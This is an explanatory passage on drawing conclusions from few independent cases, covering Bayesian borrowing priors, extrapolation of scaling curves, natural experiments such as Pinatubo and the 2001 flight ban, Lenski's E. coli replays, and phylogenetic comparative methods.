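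Measuring the same cases more precisely helps only up to a point. Even if investigators knew every effect exactly, three cases would give a 95% interval for the between-case standard deviation, τ, from about half the observed standard deviation to more than six times it. With ten cases, the interval would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value. Cases that share an origin, as related species do, carry less information than the same number of independent cases. A Bayesian analysis can still produce an answer from three cases, but the answer will depend heavily on the analyst's prior for τ.

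A single mean and spread can also hide distinct groups of patients. SAMSON's difference of 0.9 could mean that the statin adds 0.9 points to everybody's score, or that it adds 18 points for three of the 60 patients and nothing for the rest. In the second case, the effects have a spread of 3.9. If each patient's own estimate has an error of 5 points, the hierarchical model shrinks an estimate of 18 to 7.4. An analyst who knew about the two groups would be 97% sure that a patient with that estimate belonged to the affected group, and would put the effect at 17.5.

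According to *N=1-studies In Statin-intolerance; Objectifying Nocebo Effects (NISONE)*, a protocol for a newer trial, 85–95% of patients in recent studies of this kind reported no difference between statin and placebo. The other 5–15% may include some people whom the drug really affects and some who reported a difference by chance.

In practice the groups are unknown, so the analysis has to find them. *Identifying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Aggregated N-of-1 Trials Using Bayesian Clustering* (Al-Mamun and Chapple, 2026) describes a model that pools data only among patients who respond similarly. In simulated data that contained subgroups, the model identified them more accurately than a hierarchical model and shrank the estimates less. In data from real n-of-1 trials, it found several groups that the hierarchical model did not show. However, nobody knows the true groups in real data,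 and random noise can also produce apparent groups. Repeating the trial in some of the same patients would be one way to check.

### Borrowing from cases that may differ

Investigators often care about one case in particular and have many others that may not be comparable. Doctors may have a small trial in children and large ones in adults, and an AI developer may have one large training run and dozens of small ones. If the important case differs only in having more data, the hierarchical model already gives its own result more weight. In the pain example, if the patient's result had an error of 1 instead of 4, the model would give it a weight of 0.9. The greater danger is that the other cases differ systematically from the important one and dominate its estimate because there are so many of them.

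Medical statisticians have developed several ways to discount borrowed data, which Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review. They start from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the case's own data. The power prior raises the likelihood of the borrowed data to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | borrowed data)^a × initial prior(θ).

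The borrowed data count as fully as the case's own when a = 1 and not at all when a = 0. When a = 0.1, 200 borrowed patients count as about 20.

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the power that gives the best predictions:

a = d/(2ND + d).

Here *d* is the number of quantities to estimate, *N* is the number of borrowed observations, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two sources differ. However large *N* is, the borrowed data are never worth more than d/(2D) observations. Suppose 60% of patients recovered in earlier trials but the true rate in the current one is 50%. Then *D* is 0.020, and even a million earlier patients are worth only about 25 current ones. A recovery rate estimated from 25 patients has a standard error of 10 percentage points, the same as the difference between the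 two rates.

The formula requires investigators to know how much the sources differ, although a rough guess works nearly as well. They can instead try to estimate *a* from the data by giving it its own prior. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) showed that disagreement between the sources can push *a* towards zero, but agreement hardly raises it. If every value of *a* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, its average starts at 0.5 and rises only to about 0.6 after two enormous trials with identical results. This is because two trials provide only one comparison between trials, however many patients each contains. The same shortage of cases makes τ hard to estimate.

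The robust mixture prior, which Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, allows for the possibility that the borrowed data are irrelevant:

prior(θ) = w × borrowed prior(θ) + (1 − w) × vague prior(θ).

Here *w* is the probability, before seeing the case's result, that the other cases are a good guide to this one. The result then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, as in the example of the rash. The table applies this to the pain example, starting with w = 80%. Both priors have a mean of 2, but the borrowed prior has a spread of 3 and the vague one has a spread of 20.

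| Patient's own estimate | Estimate with ordinary shrinkage | Probability that the other patients are a good guide | Estimate with the robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 | 89% | 4.5 |
| 14 | 6.3 | 52% | 9.8 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 4% | 18.9 |

When the patient's own result is 20, the other patients have almost no effect on the robust mixture's estimate, whereas ordinary shrinkage still pulls the estimate down to 8.5. The mixture depends heavily on the choice of vague prior. With a spread of 2,000 instead of 20, the probability in the last row would be 71%, because a prior that wide gives hardly any probability to a result near 20.

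Borrowing is most troublesome when the borrowed data conflict moderately with the current data, because the conflict can mislead but is too small for the method to reject the borrowed data. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, studied a trial with 20 patients on the treatment, 20 controls and 15 borrowed controls. Without borrowing, the false positive rate was 2.5%. With it, the rate could reach 5.2% if the borrowed controls differed from the current ones by up to half a standard deviation. No method of borrowing improves the error rates for every possible difference between borrowed and current data. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, includes borrowing from earlier trials among its examples and covers how to evaluate a design's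 error rates.

The robust mixture can detect a conflict only after the important case has produced a result, so someone using small training runs to predict a large one that hasn't started would still be at the original 80%.

### A case larger than all the others

If cases differ in size, investigators can include size in the model by replacing the common mean μ with a line, α + βx, where *x* is usually the logarithm of size. They then pool the cases' departures from the line. AI developers use similar curves, called scaling laws, to predict the results of large training runs from small ones.

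Suppose there are four cases, at sizes 19, 20, 21 and 22 on a scale where each step means ten times larger. The investigators want to predict a case at size 25, which is a thousand times larger than the largest they have. If the cases scatter around the line with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the fitted line at size *x* is

s√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

The average size x̄ is 20.5 and the sum in the denominator is 5. At size 22 the standard error is s√(0.25 + 0.45) = 0.84s, and at size 25 it is s√(0.25 + 4.05) = 2.07s, about 2.5 times as large.

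This is the uncertainty in the line, and a new case would also scatter around it. The investigators also have to estimate *s* from only four cases. A 95% prediction interval for the new case would extend about 9.9 times their estimate of *s* in each direction.

All these figures assume that the true relationship is a straight line. Suppose it is slightly curved, lying 1 unit above the fitted line at sizes 19 and 22 and 1 unit below it at 20 and 21. Random scatter of about the same size would hide the bend. But if the curve is a parabola, it will be 19 units above the line at size 25. The investigators could allow for curvature by adding a squared term to the model, but the standard error at size 25 would then rise from 2.1s to 9.7s.

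If the model leaves out size, exchangeability fails as soon as anyone suspects that size matters, because they would expect something different from the largest case before seeing any outcomes. Once the model includes size, exchangeability applies to the departures from the line. Investigators can partly check this between sizes 19 and 22, where they have cases. For the case at 25, they have to assume that the expected departure from the extended line is zero and that the spread of possible departures is the same as for the small cases. Exchangeability fails if either assumption is wrong, and investigators can't test either one with the small cases. Many curves that nearly coincide from 19 to 22 separate widely by 25, and an effect that appears only above size 22 would leave no sign in the smaller cases. With a thousand more cases between 19 and 22, investigators could estimate the curve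 precisely there, but extending it to 25 would still require larger cases or a good theoretical reason to expect the same pattern to continue.

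## Natural experiments and replayed evolution

Climate scientists cannot start and stop a treatment on the Earth as a doctor can with a patient, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which something outside their control changes one factor independently of the other causes of the outcome. The timing of a volcanic eruption, for example, does not depend on whether a cool year is coming, so if a cool year follows, the main rival explanation is coincidence. Multiple-baseline studies guard against coincidence by staggering the start of treatment, but an eruption has only one starting date.

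### The eruption of Mount Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*, it threw 20 to 30 million tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed sulfuric acid droplets, which winds spread around the world. Such droplets cool the surface because they reflect sunlight more effectively than they trap heat from the ground.

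By September, James Hansen's team at NASA had estimated that Pinatubo would disturb the Earth's energy balance about 1.7 times as much as the 1982 eruption of El Chichón. The team entered this estimate into a climate model it had already used to predict greenhouse warming. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that 1991 would still be one of the warmest years on record, that strong cooling would begin late that year and peak late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. The team warned that a developing El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, could delay the coldest point until 1993.

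The model predicted cooling of about half a degree Celsius. Parker, Wilson and colleagues, in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, found that the global average surface temperature fell by up to 0.5°C for some months in mid-1992. In two northern winters, however, the continents were warmer than the model predicted, because the eruption had altered atmospheric circulation. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (1996), in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*, add that the model somewhat overestimated the surface cooling.

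Researchers later used the eruption to test one part of climate models, the feedback from water vapour. Warm air can hold more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, so warming leads to further warming. Models suggest that this roughly doubles the surface warming from greenhouse gases. After an eruption the feedback should work in reverse, with cooler air becoming drier and trapping less heat.

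In *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002) ran a climate model three times with the volcanic droplets and three times without, and took the difference as the effect of the eruption. They then repeated the runs with the water vapor feedback switched off. From June 1991 to December 1995, the observed cooling averaged 0.30°C. The model gave 0.31°C with the feedback and 0.19°C without it.

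How strongly these averages favour the feedback depends on the error in the observed figure. Hansen, Sato and colleagues put the uncertainty in the average cooling after five large eruptions at 0.05 to 0.1°C, because temperature varies even without eruptions and the result depends on which months before the eruption are used as the baseline. If the error in the Pinatubo average is bell-shaped, the likelihood ratio in favour of the feedback is about 11 for an error of 0.05°C and less than 2 for an error of 0.1°C.

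The measurements of water vapour are more convincing. Satellites showed that the total amount in the atmosphere fell by about 3% at the coldest point, as it did in the model. Soden and colleagues also looked at infrared radiation at a wavelength sensitive to high-altitude humidity. If the upper air had not dried out, the temperature calculated from this radiation would have fallen by about 0.8°C, more than twice the observed drop. Clouds could in principle have amplified the cooling instead, but they would not explain the drying. Soden and colleagues caution that an eruption is an imperfect stand-in for global warming, because it affects the Earth's energy balance differently.

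### The flight ban of September 2001

Contrails are the trails of ice cloud that form behind jet aircraft. They reflect sunlight by day and trap heat at night, so they should narrow the gap between the day's highest temperature and the night's lowest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States grounded all commercial aircraft for three days, and the contrails disappeared.

Travis, Carleton and Lauritsen (2002), in *Contrails reduce daily temperature range*, compared temperatures at about 4,000 weather stations during the flight ban with those on the same dates from 1971 to 2000. The daily temperature range was 1.1°C above normal during the ban. It rose by 1.8°C relative to the three-day periods before and after, the largest such increase for those dates in the record. In regions where contrails are usually most common, the increase was more than twice the national average.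 Travis and colleagues attributed at least part of the increase to the absence of contrails.

A single weather system can cover hundreds of the four thousand stations, so counting the stations as replicates would be pseudoreplication. It makes more sense to compare years. If each of the 31 Septembers was equally likely to have the largest jump, the probability that 2001 would have it is 1/31, or about 3%. An n-of-1 trial with five pairs of periods can reach a similarly low probability.

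Other researchers soon found a simpler explanation in the weather. Kalkstein and Balling (2004), in *Impact of unusually clear weather on United States daily temperature range*, concluded that clear skies more than accounted for the change. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Do contrails significantly reduce daily temperature range?*, found that the range also went from low to high to low on the same dates in 1975, with larger swings than in 2001. The range tended to be wider in years with less low cloud (correlation −0.71), and there was little low cloud during the flight ban. High cloud, which includes contrails, had hardly any effect.

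The timing also did not match the flight ban. Van Wijngaarden (2011), in *Examination of diurnal temperature range at coterminous U.S. stations*, calculated the range for each day and found that it had been rising since 8 September, before the ban, and fell from the 11th to the 14th. The area with unusually wide ranges moved east across the country, as weather systems do. Canada also restricted flights, but its temperatures showed no similar change.

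The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test. In early April 2020, flights worldwide fell to about 40% of the 2019 level. Digby, Gillett and colleagues (2021), in *An Observational Constraint on Aviation-Induced Cirrus From the COVID-19-Induced Flight Disruption*, detected no change in high cloud or in the daily temperature range. Contrails may still affect the temperature range, but the effect is too small to distinguish from the weather.

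Cloud cover did not influence the decision to ground the aircraft, so in that respect the ban was as good a natural experiment as the eruption. Unrelated timing prevents systematic bias, but the weather can still happen to be unusual during one three-day period, just as a single coin toss can put a patient on the better drug in the worst week of the hay fever season. Pinatubo's effect, by contrast, was large compared with the usual variation in the global average, and it lasted long enough for passing weather to even out.

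Hansen's team had also predicted the size of the cooling and its course over several years, which an unrelated cold spell would have been unlikely to match. Travis and colleagues gave no figure for the change that missing contrails should produce, so a wide range of results could have seemed to confirm their idea. When researchers checked other consequences of the two explanations, they found that the air had dried out after the eruption as the model predicted, but the daily timing and the Canadian records did not fit the contrail explanation.

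### Likely outcomes and flukes

Pinatubo and the flight ban concern what one change did to the Earth. Evolutionary biologists often want to know whether the same starting point would lead to the same result again. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* that it would not. He imagined rewinding the tape of life and replaying it, and doubted that anything like humans would evolve even in a million replays.

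Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould described the thought experiment in two ways. In one version, the replay starts from identical conditions, so only chance can make the outcome different. This is a rerun, like giving Ann the same pill for the same headache. In the other, some small detail differs at the start, which is closer to a counterfactual.

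When related animals settle in similar places, their evolution is something like a replay. *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico have evolved several body types, each suited to a different part of the habitat, such as twigs or the lower trunks of trees. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes research by Losos and others showing that the types evolved separately on each island. A type rarely evolved twice on the same island, which suggests that the first lizards to occupy a niche kept others out.

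But these lizards all started with similar genes and a similar way of growing. Day geckos spread across islands in the Indian Ocean with conditions much like those in the Caribbean, but they evolved a different set of body types. The aye-aye, a lemur, digs grubs out of dead wood as woodpeckers do, but with a finger instead of a beak. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and less so among distant ones. The Caribbean lizards are good evidence that an *Anolis* lizard on such an island is likely to give rise to these body types, but they don't show how likely lizards were to evolve in the first place.

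Geerat Vermeij looked for repetition across the history of life. Of 78 major innovations, he found 55 that had evolved more than once and 23 that had apparently evolved only once. Those 23 were older on average. Vermeij argued that some of them may have evolved several times, because small groups that died out long ago often leave no trace. Blount objects that Vermeij's standard for independent origins was loose, because two lineages can evolve the same feature separately but build it with genes that both inherited from a common ancestor.

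Even an innovation that truly evolved only once need not have been improbable. Organisms have evolved two basic ways of getting energy from light, using either chlorophyll or a molecule called retinal. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) attributes the absence of a third to competition. Once the first two were widespread, they would have outcompeted any newcomer, however easily it could have evolved on an empty planet. When one success prevents others in this way, which is a form of interference, we would expect a single origin whether the innovation was easy or hard to evolve.

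### Replaying evolution in flasks

Biologists have since used bacteria to perform small versions of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could perform. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Each lives in its own flask of liquid containing a little glucose. Every day the laboratory transfers 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample, which researchers can later thaw and grow again.

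The populations have changed in many of the same ways. All twelve grow faster than their ancestor, have larger cells and have lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. Mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same point in the DNA. Whether evolution has repeated itself therefore depends on how precisely one describes the outcome. Blount and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a survey of 51 laboratory studies, in which populations tended to diverge more in their genes than in their fitness.

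The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, some bacteria in one population gained a weak ability to do so. After generation 33,000, stronger citrate users took over and the population grew several times larger. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the trait after more than 65,000 generations.

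The ability to use citrate might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time in any of the flasks, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. If one rare mutation was enough, bacteria from an early frozen sample would be as likely to evolve the trait as bacteria from a late one. Suppose half of a set of replays started from early samples and half from late ones, and eight replays produced citrate users. If both kinds of sample were equally likely to evolve the trait, the probability that all eight came from late samples would be 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256.

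Blount restarted the population from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The trait evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral type, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. If each cell gains the trait with probability *p*, the chance that none of *N* cells gains it is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/N. The ancestor's rate was therefore probably below 4 in 10 trillion. The results support the second explanation, that earlier mutations had made the trait easier to evolve.

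DNA sequencing showed how the bacteria came to use citrate. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error put a duplicate of the gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen, and extra copies later strengthened the effect.

The bacteria also had to survive long enough for this improvement to happen. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the trait would have been slightly useful to the ancestor. But Blount and colleagues explain that other bacteria were rapidly becoming better at using glucose at that stage, and rare citrate users could not compete. Those adaptations then made the trait harmful for a time, until further mutations made it slightly useful again.

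In 2016 another research group reported that *E. coli* evolves the trait much sooner when conditions select directly for it. The group argued that the bacteria had not evolved any new genetic information. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called the debate more about semantics than science. Blount and colleagues replied that the new mutants had appeared only under prolonged, intense and focused selection.

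Both findings can be correct, because the probability of the trait depends on the environment as well as the genes. Even a weak ability to use citrate is a great advantage when citrate is almost the only food, but in Lenski's flasks fresh glucose arrives every day. The 2016 result, however, rules out the stronger claim that *E. coli* was very unlikely to evolve the trait without this population's particular history.

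### What a replay estimates

A replay estimates the probability of an outcome given the state of the population at the branching point and the conditions that follow. If *A* is the outcome and *s* is the state, this probability is P(A | s). The probability from the very beginning is an average over all the states that the population might have reached by then:

P(A | start) = Σ P(s | start) × P(A | s).

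Suppose one population in ten acquires the early mutations needed to use citrate, and half of those populations go on to use it. Replays that start after the early mutations will succeed half of the time, but the probability from the beginning is only 5%. Lenski's twelve original populations provide a direct estimate of the probability from the beginning under the conditions in his flasks. One of the twelve evolved to use citrate, which gives an estimate of about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 38%.

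Replays can also suggest that the original outcome was unusual. In the population that evolved citrate use, a type that could not use citrate lived alongside the citrate users for thousands of generations and then died out. *Replaying evolution to test the cause of extinction of one ecotype in an experimentally evolved population* describes 20 replays that tested whether the citrate users had inevitably driven it to extinction. Each replay started from a sample frozen within 500 generations of the extinction and ran for 500 generations, and the type survived in all of them. If extinction had a probability *p* in each replay, the probability of 20 survivals would be (1 − p)²⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is above 14%. So the extinction was either fairly unlikely or due to some disturbance that the replays did not reproduce.

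Researchers can find out why an outcome was likely by comparing replays from different starting points and then altering the genes they suspect. In another of the twelve populations, one lineage overtook a rival that had been fitter early on. Replays from early samples showed that the eventual winners were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. The researchers altered the bacteria's DNA and traced this advantage to an interaction between mutations at two places in the genome.

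Biologists cannot use this method to test what Gould said about humans, because nobody has a frozen sample of the animals that lived 500 million years ago. They have to rely on living species and fossils, which all come from the one history that happened.

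## Counting independent events on an evolutionary tree

All living species are branches of one evolutionary tree, or phylogeny, and close relatives are often alike because they inherited the same features. A comparison of thousands of species may therefore include far fewer independent events. More than a thousand species of bats have wings, for example, but bats evolved wings only once. AI models fine-tuned from the same original can be alike for a similar reason.

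### Two groups and one old split

Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) showed that treating related species as independent data points can badly mislead. He imagined two clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants) that separated long ago and much later split into 20 species each. Two unrelated traits evolved at random, and one clade happened to end up with higher values of both. When the 40 species are plotted, they form two clusters, and an ordinary regression line through them has a significant slope (p < 0.05). The traits are unrelated within each cluster, so the slope comes entirely from the difference between the clusters, and a straight line can always join two points. Felsenstein reckoned that the graph contains closer to 3 independent points than 40.

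Picking species at random does not make them independent. If two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical ones, a biologist who samples 50 of the 200 is still, in effect, comparing two species. Some biologists had tried using genera as their data points, but genera share ancestors too, and they differ enormously in age. The fruit fly genus *Drosophila* may be as old as the order of primates.

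Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *A Guided Tour of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods for Studying Trait Evolution*, cite a comparison of 566 relationships between traits from 65 studies. The relationships looked stronger, and the p-values were lower, when researchers mistakenly treated species as independent.

### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between relatives, which he called contrasts. If two sister species differ in leg length, the difference must have arisen after they separated. It is therefore independent of the difference between another pair of sisters, which arose on other branches.

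The method assumes that traits evolve by Brownian motion, a long series of small random steps up or down, so the variance of the total change is proportional to elapsed time. Suppose lizard species A and B separated two million years ago, as did C and D, and the two pairs separated nine million years ago. Species A, B, C and D have legs 42, 46, 58 and 62 mm long, and lay 3, 1, 11 and 9 eggs at a time. Across the four species, the correlation between leg length and number of eggs is 0.88.

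Species A has legs 4 mm shorter than species B's and lays two more eggs. Each species has evolved separately for two million years, for a total of four million. We divide both differences by √4 to put them on the same scale as differences that took more or less time to arise. C and D give the same result.

We then replace each pair with an estimate of its common ancestor, which is the average of the two species, with more weight on the one with the shorter branch if the branches differ. The estimated ancestors have legs of 44 and 60 mm and lay 2 and 10 eggs. Each sits at the end of a branch seven million years long. To allow for error in the estimate, we lengthen that branch by v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the two branches we removed. Here that adds one million years, making each branch eight million years long, so we divide the differences between the two ancestors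 by √16.

| Comparison | Difference in leg length (mm) | Difference in eggs | Divide by | Scaled contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −4 | 2 | 2 | −2 and 1 |
| C minus D | −4 | 2 | 2 | −2 and 1 |
| Ancestor of A and B minus ancestor of C and D | −16 | −8 | 4 | −4 and −2 |

With *n* species, the procedure gives *n* − 1 contrasts. We measure their correlation around zero because the order of subtraction is arbitrary, and reversing it would flip both signs. The products of the paired contrasts sum to −2 − 2 + 8 = 4, and the squares sum to 24 for legs and 6 for eggs, so the correlation is 4/√(24 × 6), or 0.33. The old split still suggests that lizards with long legs lay more eggs, but it now counts as one comparison out of three, and the other two suggest the opposite.

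Biologists who do not know the whole tree can use a simpler version, which compares pairs of related species, such as two seals, two whales and two bats. They choose the pairs so that the branches connecting one pair do not overlap with those connecting another. Felsenstein credited the idea to a student whose name he could not trace. If the traits are unrelated, the species in each pair with more of one trait is equally likely to have more or less of the other. The probability that all *k* pairs differ in the predicted direction is therefore 1/2^k, as in an n-of-1 trial with *k* pairs of periods. This version discards at least half of the data.

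### Generalized least squares

In 1989 Alan Grafen pointed out that independent contrasts are a form of regression. In phylogenetic generalized least squares, the species remain the data points, and the analyst specifies how closely their errors should resemble one another. The estimated coefficients are

β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y,

where *y* lists the numbers of eggs, *X* contains the leg lengths and a column of ones for the intercept, and *C* gives the expected covariance between each pair of errors. Under Brownian motion, the covariance is proportional to the history that two species share. Lizards A and B share seven of their nine million years, so their errors have a correlation of 7/9. A and C share none of this history, so theirs have a correlation of zero.

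Ordinary regression on the four lizards gives 0.44 extra eggs per millimetre of leg. Generalized least squares gives 0.17, which is also the slope through the three contrasts. Under the same assumptions, the effective sample size for estimating the average number of eggs is 2.25 species rather than four.

The regression form can include several explanatory traits at once. Cornwallis and Griffin describe a study of 68 vertebrate species in which population size, generation time, age at maturity and number of offspring were each separately associated with the mutation rate. Later versions, called phylogenetic mixed models, can also handle repeated measurements of a species and categorical traits, such as eye colour.

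### Independent errors, not independent species

Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018) point out in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* that regression requires independent errors, which are the departures from the line. Biologists often justify these methods by saying, incorrectly, that the data points themselves must be independent. Suppose the thickness of a mammal's fur depends only on the climate where it lives now, apart from random variation in each species. Related species may live in similar climates and have similar fur, but their departures from the line are unrelated, so ordinary regression works. Felsenstein mentioned this exception in 1985. Researchers usually still need the tree to check whether it applies.

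The right method also depends on what causes what. Uyeda and colleagues give an invented example in which being large makes a bird species rarer, migrating makes it more common, and nobody has recorded which species migrate. If being large leads birds to migrate, the two effects nearly cancel, and ordinary regression correctly estimates the small net effect. If migrating leads birds to become large, the only effect of size is to make a species rarer. Phylogenetic regression is then the better method, because migration is an unmeasured cause that related species share. Both sets of causes can produce exactly the same data, so the biologist has to choose between them on other grounds.

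### One large shift

With independent contrasts, the old split counts only once, but a sufficiently extreme observation can still dominate the analysis. Uyeda and colleagues simulated two clades in which two traits evolved independently. On the branch leading to one clade, they added a sudden jump in each trait, and the two jumps were independent in size and direction. The contrasts still often showed a significant correlation, and the proportion of false results rose steeply as the jumps grew relative to normal evolution. Generalized least squares was also vulnerable to this error.

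Forty species give 39 contrasts. Suppose the two traits are uncorrelated across 38 of them, which have a typical size of 1, and the contrast across the old split is 5 for both traits. The overall correlation is 25/(38 + 25), or about 0.40, with a p-value of about 0.01. Without that one contrast, the correlation is zero. Such a large jump is very improbable under Brownian motion, so the p-value is valid only if jumps do not happen.

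Analysts can check whether the result holds after removing extreme contrasts. Wang, Edge and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic remedy, borrowed from genetics, in *Characterizing and mitigating confounding by unreplicated evolutionary events in phylogenetic regression*. They add the leading eigenvectors of the matrix *C*, which describe the main patterns of relatedness, as extra explanatory variables. In the lizard example, this means adding a variable that separates A and B from C and D. The slope then depends only on the two recent contrasts and changes from 0.17 to −0.5. However, the analysis ignores the old split even if long legs really did lead to larger clutches. Variables that mainly capture the deepest splits should also help less when the jump is on a small, recent branch.

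Real data can have the same problem. Scales and colleagues studied the proportion of fast-twitch muscle fibres in 22 lizard species and found that it depended on how the animals escaped predators. Horned lizards, which rely on camouflage, differ from the others in many ways, so a single change in their ancestor might explain the result. Uyeda and colleagues fitted a model that combined the escape hypothesis with shifts at any point on the tree. They found intermediate weight for the hypothesis, and the only well-supported shift was on the branch leading to horned lizards. The data still support the original conclusion, but less strongly than they had seemed to.

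### Darwin's scenario

The problem is most severe when two traits each arose once, on the same branch. All mammals descend from an ancestor with hair and mammary glands, and no other living animals have either. Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn called this pattern Darwin's scenario. Darwin had warned against drawing conclusions from such cases.

Mark Pagel's 1994 test, the standard one for traits that are either present or absent, compares two models. In the independent model, each trait appears and disappears at its own constant rates. In the correlated model, those rates depend on whether the other trait is present. Maddison and FitzJohn showed in 2015 that the test almost always favours the correlated model in Darwin's scenario, even though the traits coincided only once.

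Uyeda and colleagues worked out why by comparing two models. Let *T* be the total length of all the branches and *t* the length of the branch where both traits arose. If each trait arose once, independently and at a random point on the tree, the probability that both arose on that branch is (t/T)². If the second trait always accompanies the first, the probability is t/T. The likelihood ratio in favour of the correlated model is therefore T/t.

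If the branches add up to 5,000 million years and the branch leading to mammals is 100 million years long, the likelihood ratio is 50. Adding another 5,000 million years of fish and insect branches without hair or milk raises the ratio to 100. The increase is defensible because the traits had more opportunities to arise separately and did not.

But the calculation holds only if the biologist chose the traits without knowing where they occur. Someone who picks hair and mammary glands because both are distinctive of mammals is certain to find them on the same branch, whether or not the traits are connected, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

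The calculation also assumes that a trait is equally likely to arise at any point on the tree. If evolution on the branch leading to mammals was 20 times as fast as elsewhere, that branch counts as 2,000 million years out of 6,900 million, and the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 3.5.

### Sample size and hidden rates

Gardner and Organ (2021), in *Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, attribute the false results partly to a shortage of independent changes, which they call a small evolutionary sample size. Pagel's model also does not allow both traits to change at once, so the path to mammals must include an animal with hair but no mammary glands, or the reverse, and no living species can show how quickly such animals evolved. Other models that Gardner and Organ tested produced false results less often, but still did so when there were few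 changes. Cornwallis and Griffin advise researchers to consider whether a statistical analysis is appropriate if a trait has evolved fewer than ten times.

Counting independent evolutionary events requires reconstructing the past. *Summarizing Evolutionary Trajectories from Phylogenetic Character Maps of Discrete Traits* (McHugh and Landis, 2026) merges lineages that went through the same changes at the same times, so that a history shared by several species counts once. Applied to the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, this method found considerably more distinct histories than the best-fitting standard model predicted. The best-fitting available model can therefore still misrepresent how evolution happened.

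Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, attribute false correlations to the independent model, which allows each trait only one set of rates for the whole tree. Because the correlated model allows the rates to vary, it fits better if evolution speeds up in one clade for any reason, even when the traits are unrelated.

Their remedy is an independent model with hidden rates. Each lineage belongs to one of two classes with different rates of evolution, and the software infers these unobserved classes from the pattern of changes. Such models have corrected other mistakes. An analysis of lizards and snakes that used a single set of rates suggested that their common ancestor gave birth to live young. Models that let the rates vary indicated that it laid eggs, which biologists consider far more plausible.

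Boyko and Beaulieu tested the remedy on simulated trees of 100 species. They first altered Darwin's scenario slightly by adding species with only one of the two traits. The table gives the evidence ratio in favour of the correlated model. This ratio is similar to a likelihood ratio but penalises a model for each extra estimated rate.

| Where the species with one trait were added | Compared with the simple independent model | Compared with the hidden-rate model |
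|---|---|---|
| Outside the clade | 59.5 | 2.4 |
| Inside the clade | 78.2 | 3.2 |
| Both | 11.4 | 0.2 |

The hidden rates removed most of the false support, but in the strict version of Darwin's scenario the correlated model still won by about 80 to 1. Boyko and Beaulieu then simplified the hidden-rate model by giving both traits the same rates, and it beat the correlated model by about 26 to 1. But the simplified model has three fewer rates to estimate, which alone accounts for a factor of 20 of that ratio. The two models fit the data almost equally well, so the result reflects a preference for simplicity much more than evidence that the traits evolved independently.

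### Causation from one joint origin

Even a perfect test for coincidence would not show why hair and mammary glands evolved on the same branch. Hair might have helped the glands to evolve, the glands might have favoured hair, or a third change might have led to both. All three explanations predict both traits on the same branch and in the same living species, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, however many species are added to the tree. A statistic calculated only from which species have the traits therefore cannot identify the cause.

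Uyeda and colleagues add that the question is often unclear. We can see without a test that hair and mammary glands occur together among living animals. But we have only one case from which to judge whether another lineage that evolved hair would also evolve mammary glands. Boyko and Beaulieu also accept that no statistical adjustment can provide a satisfying test of two traits that each arose once.

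Such traits may still be causally connected, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Gardner and Organ recommend consilience, or agreement between different kinds of evidence, such as biogeography and embryo development. A connection between hair and mammary glands, for example, would be more plausible if the same genes controlled the growth of both. Fossils that showed one trait well before the other would rule out some explanations.

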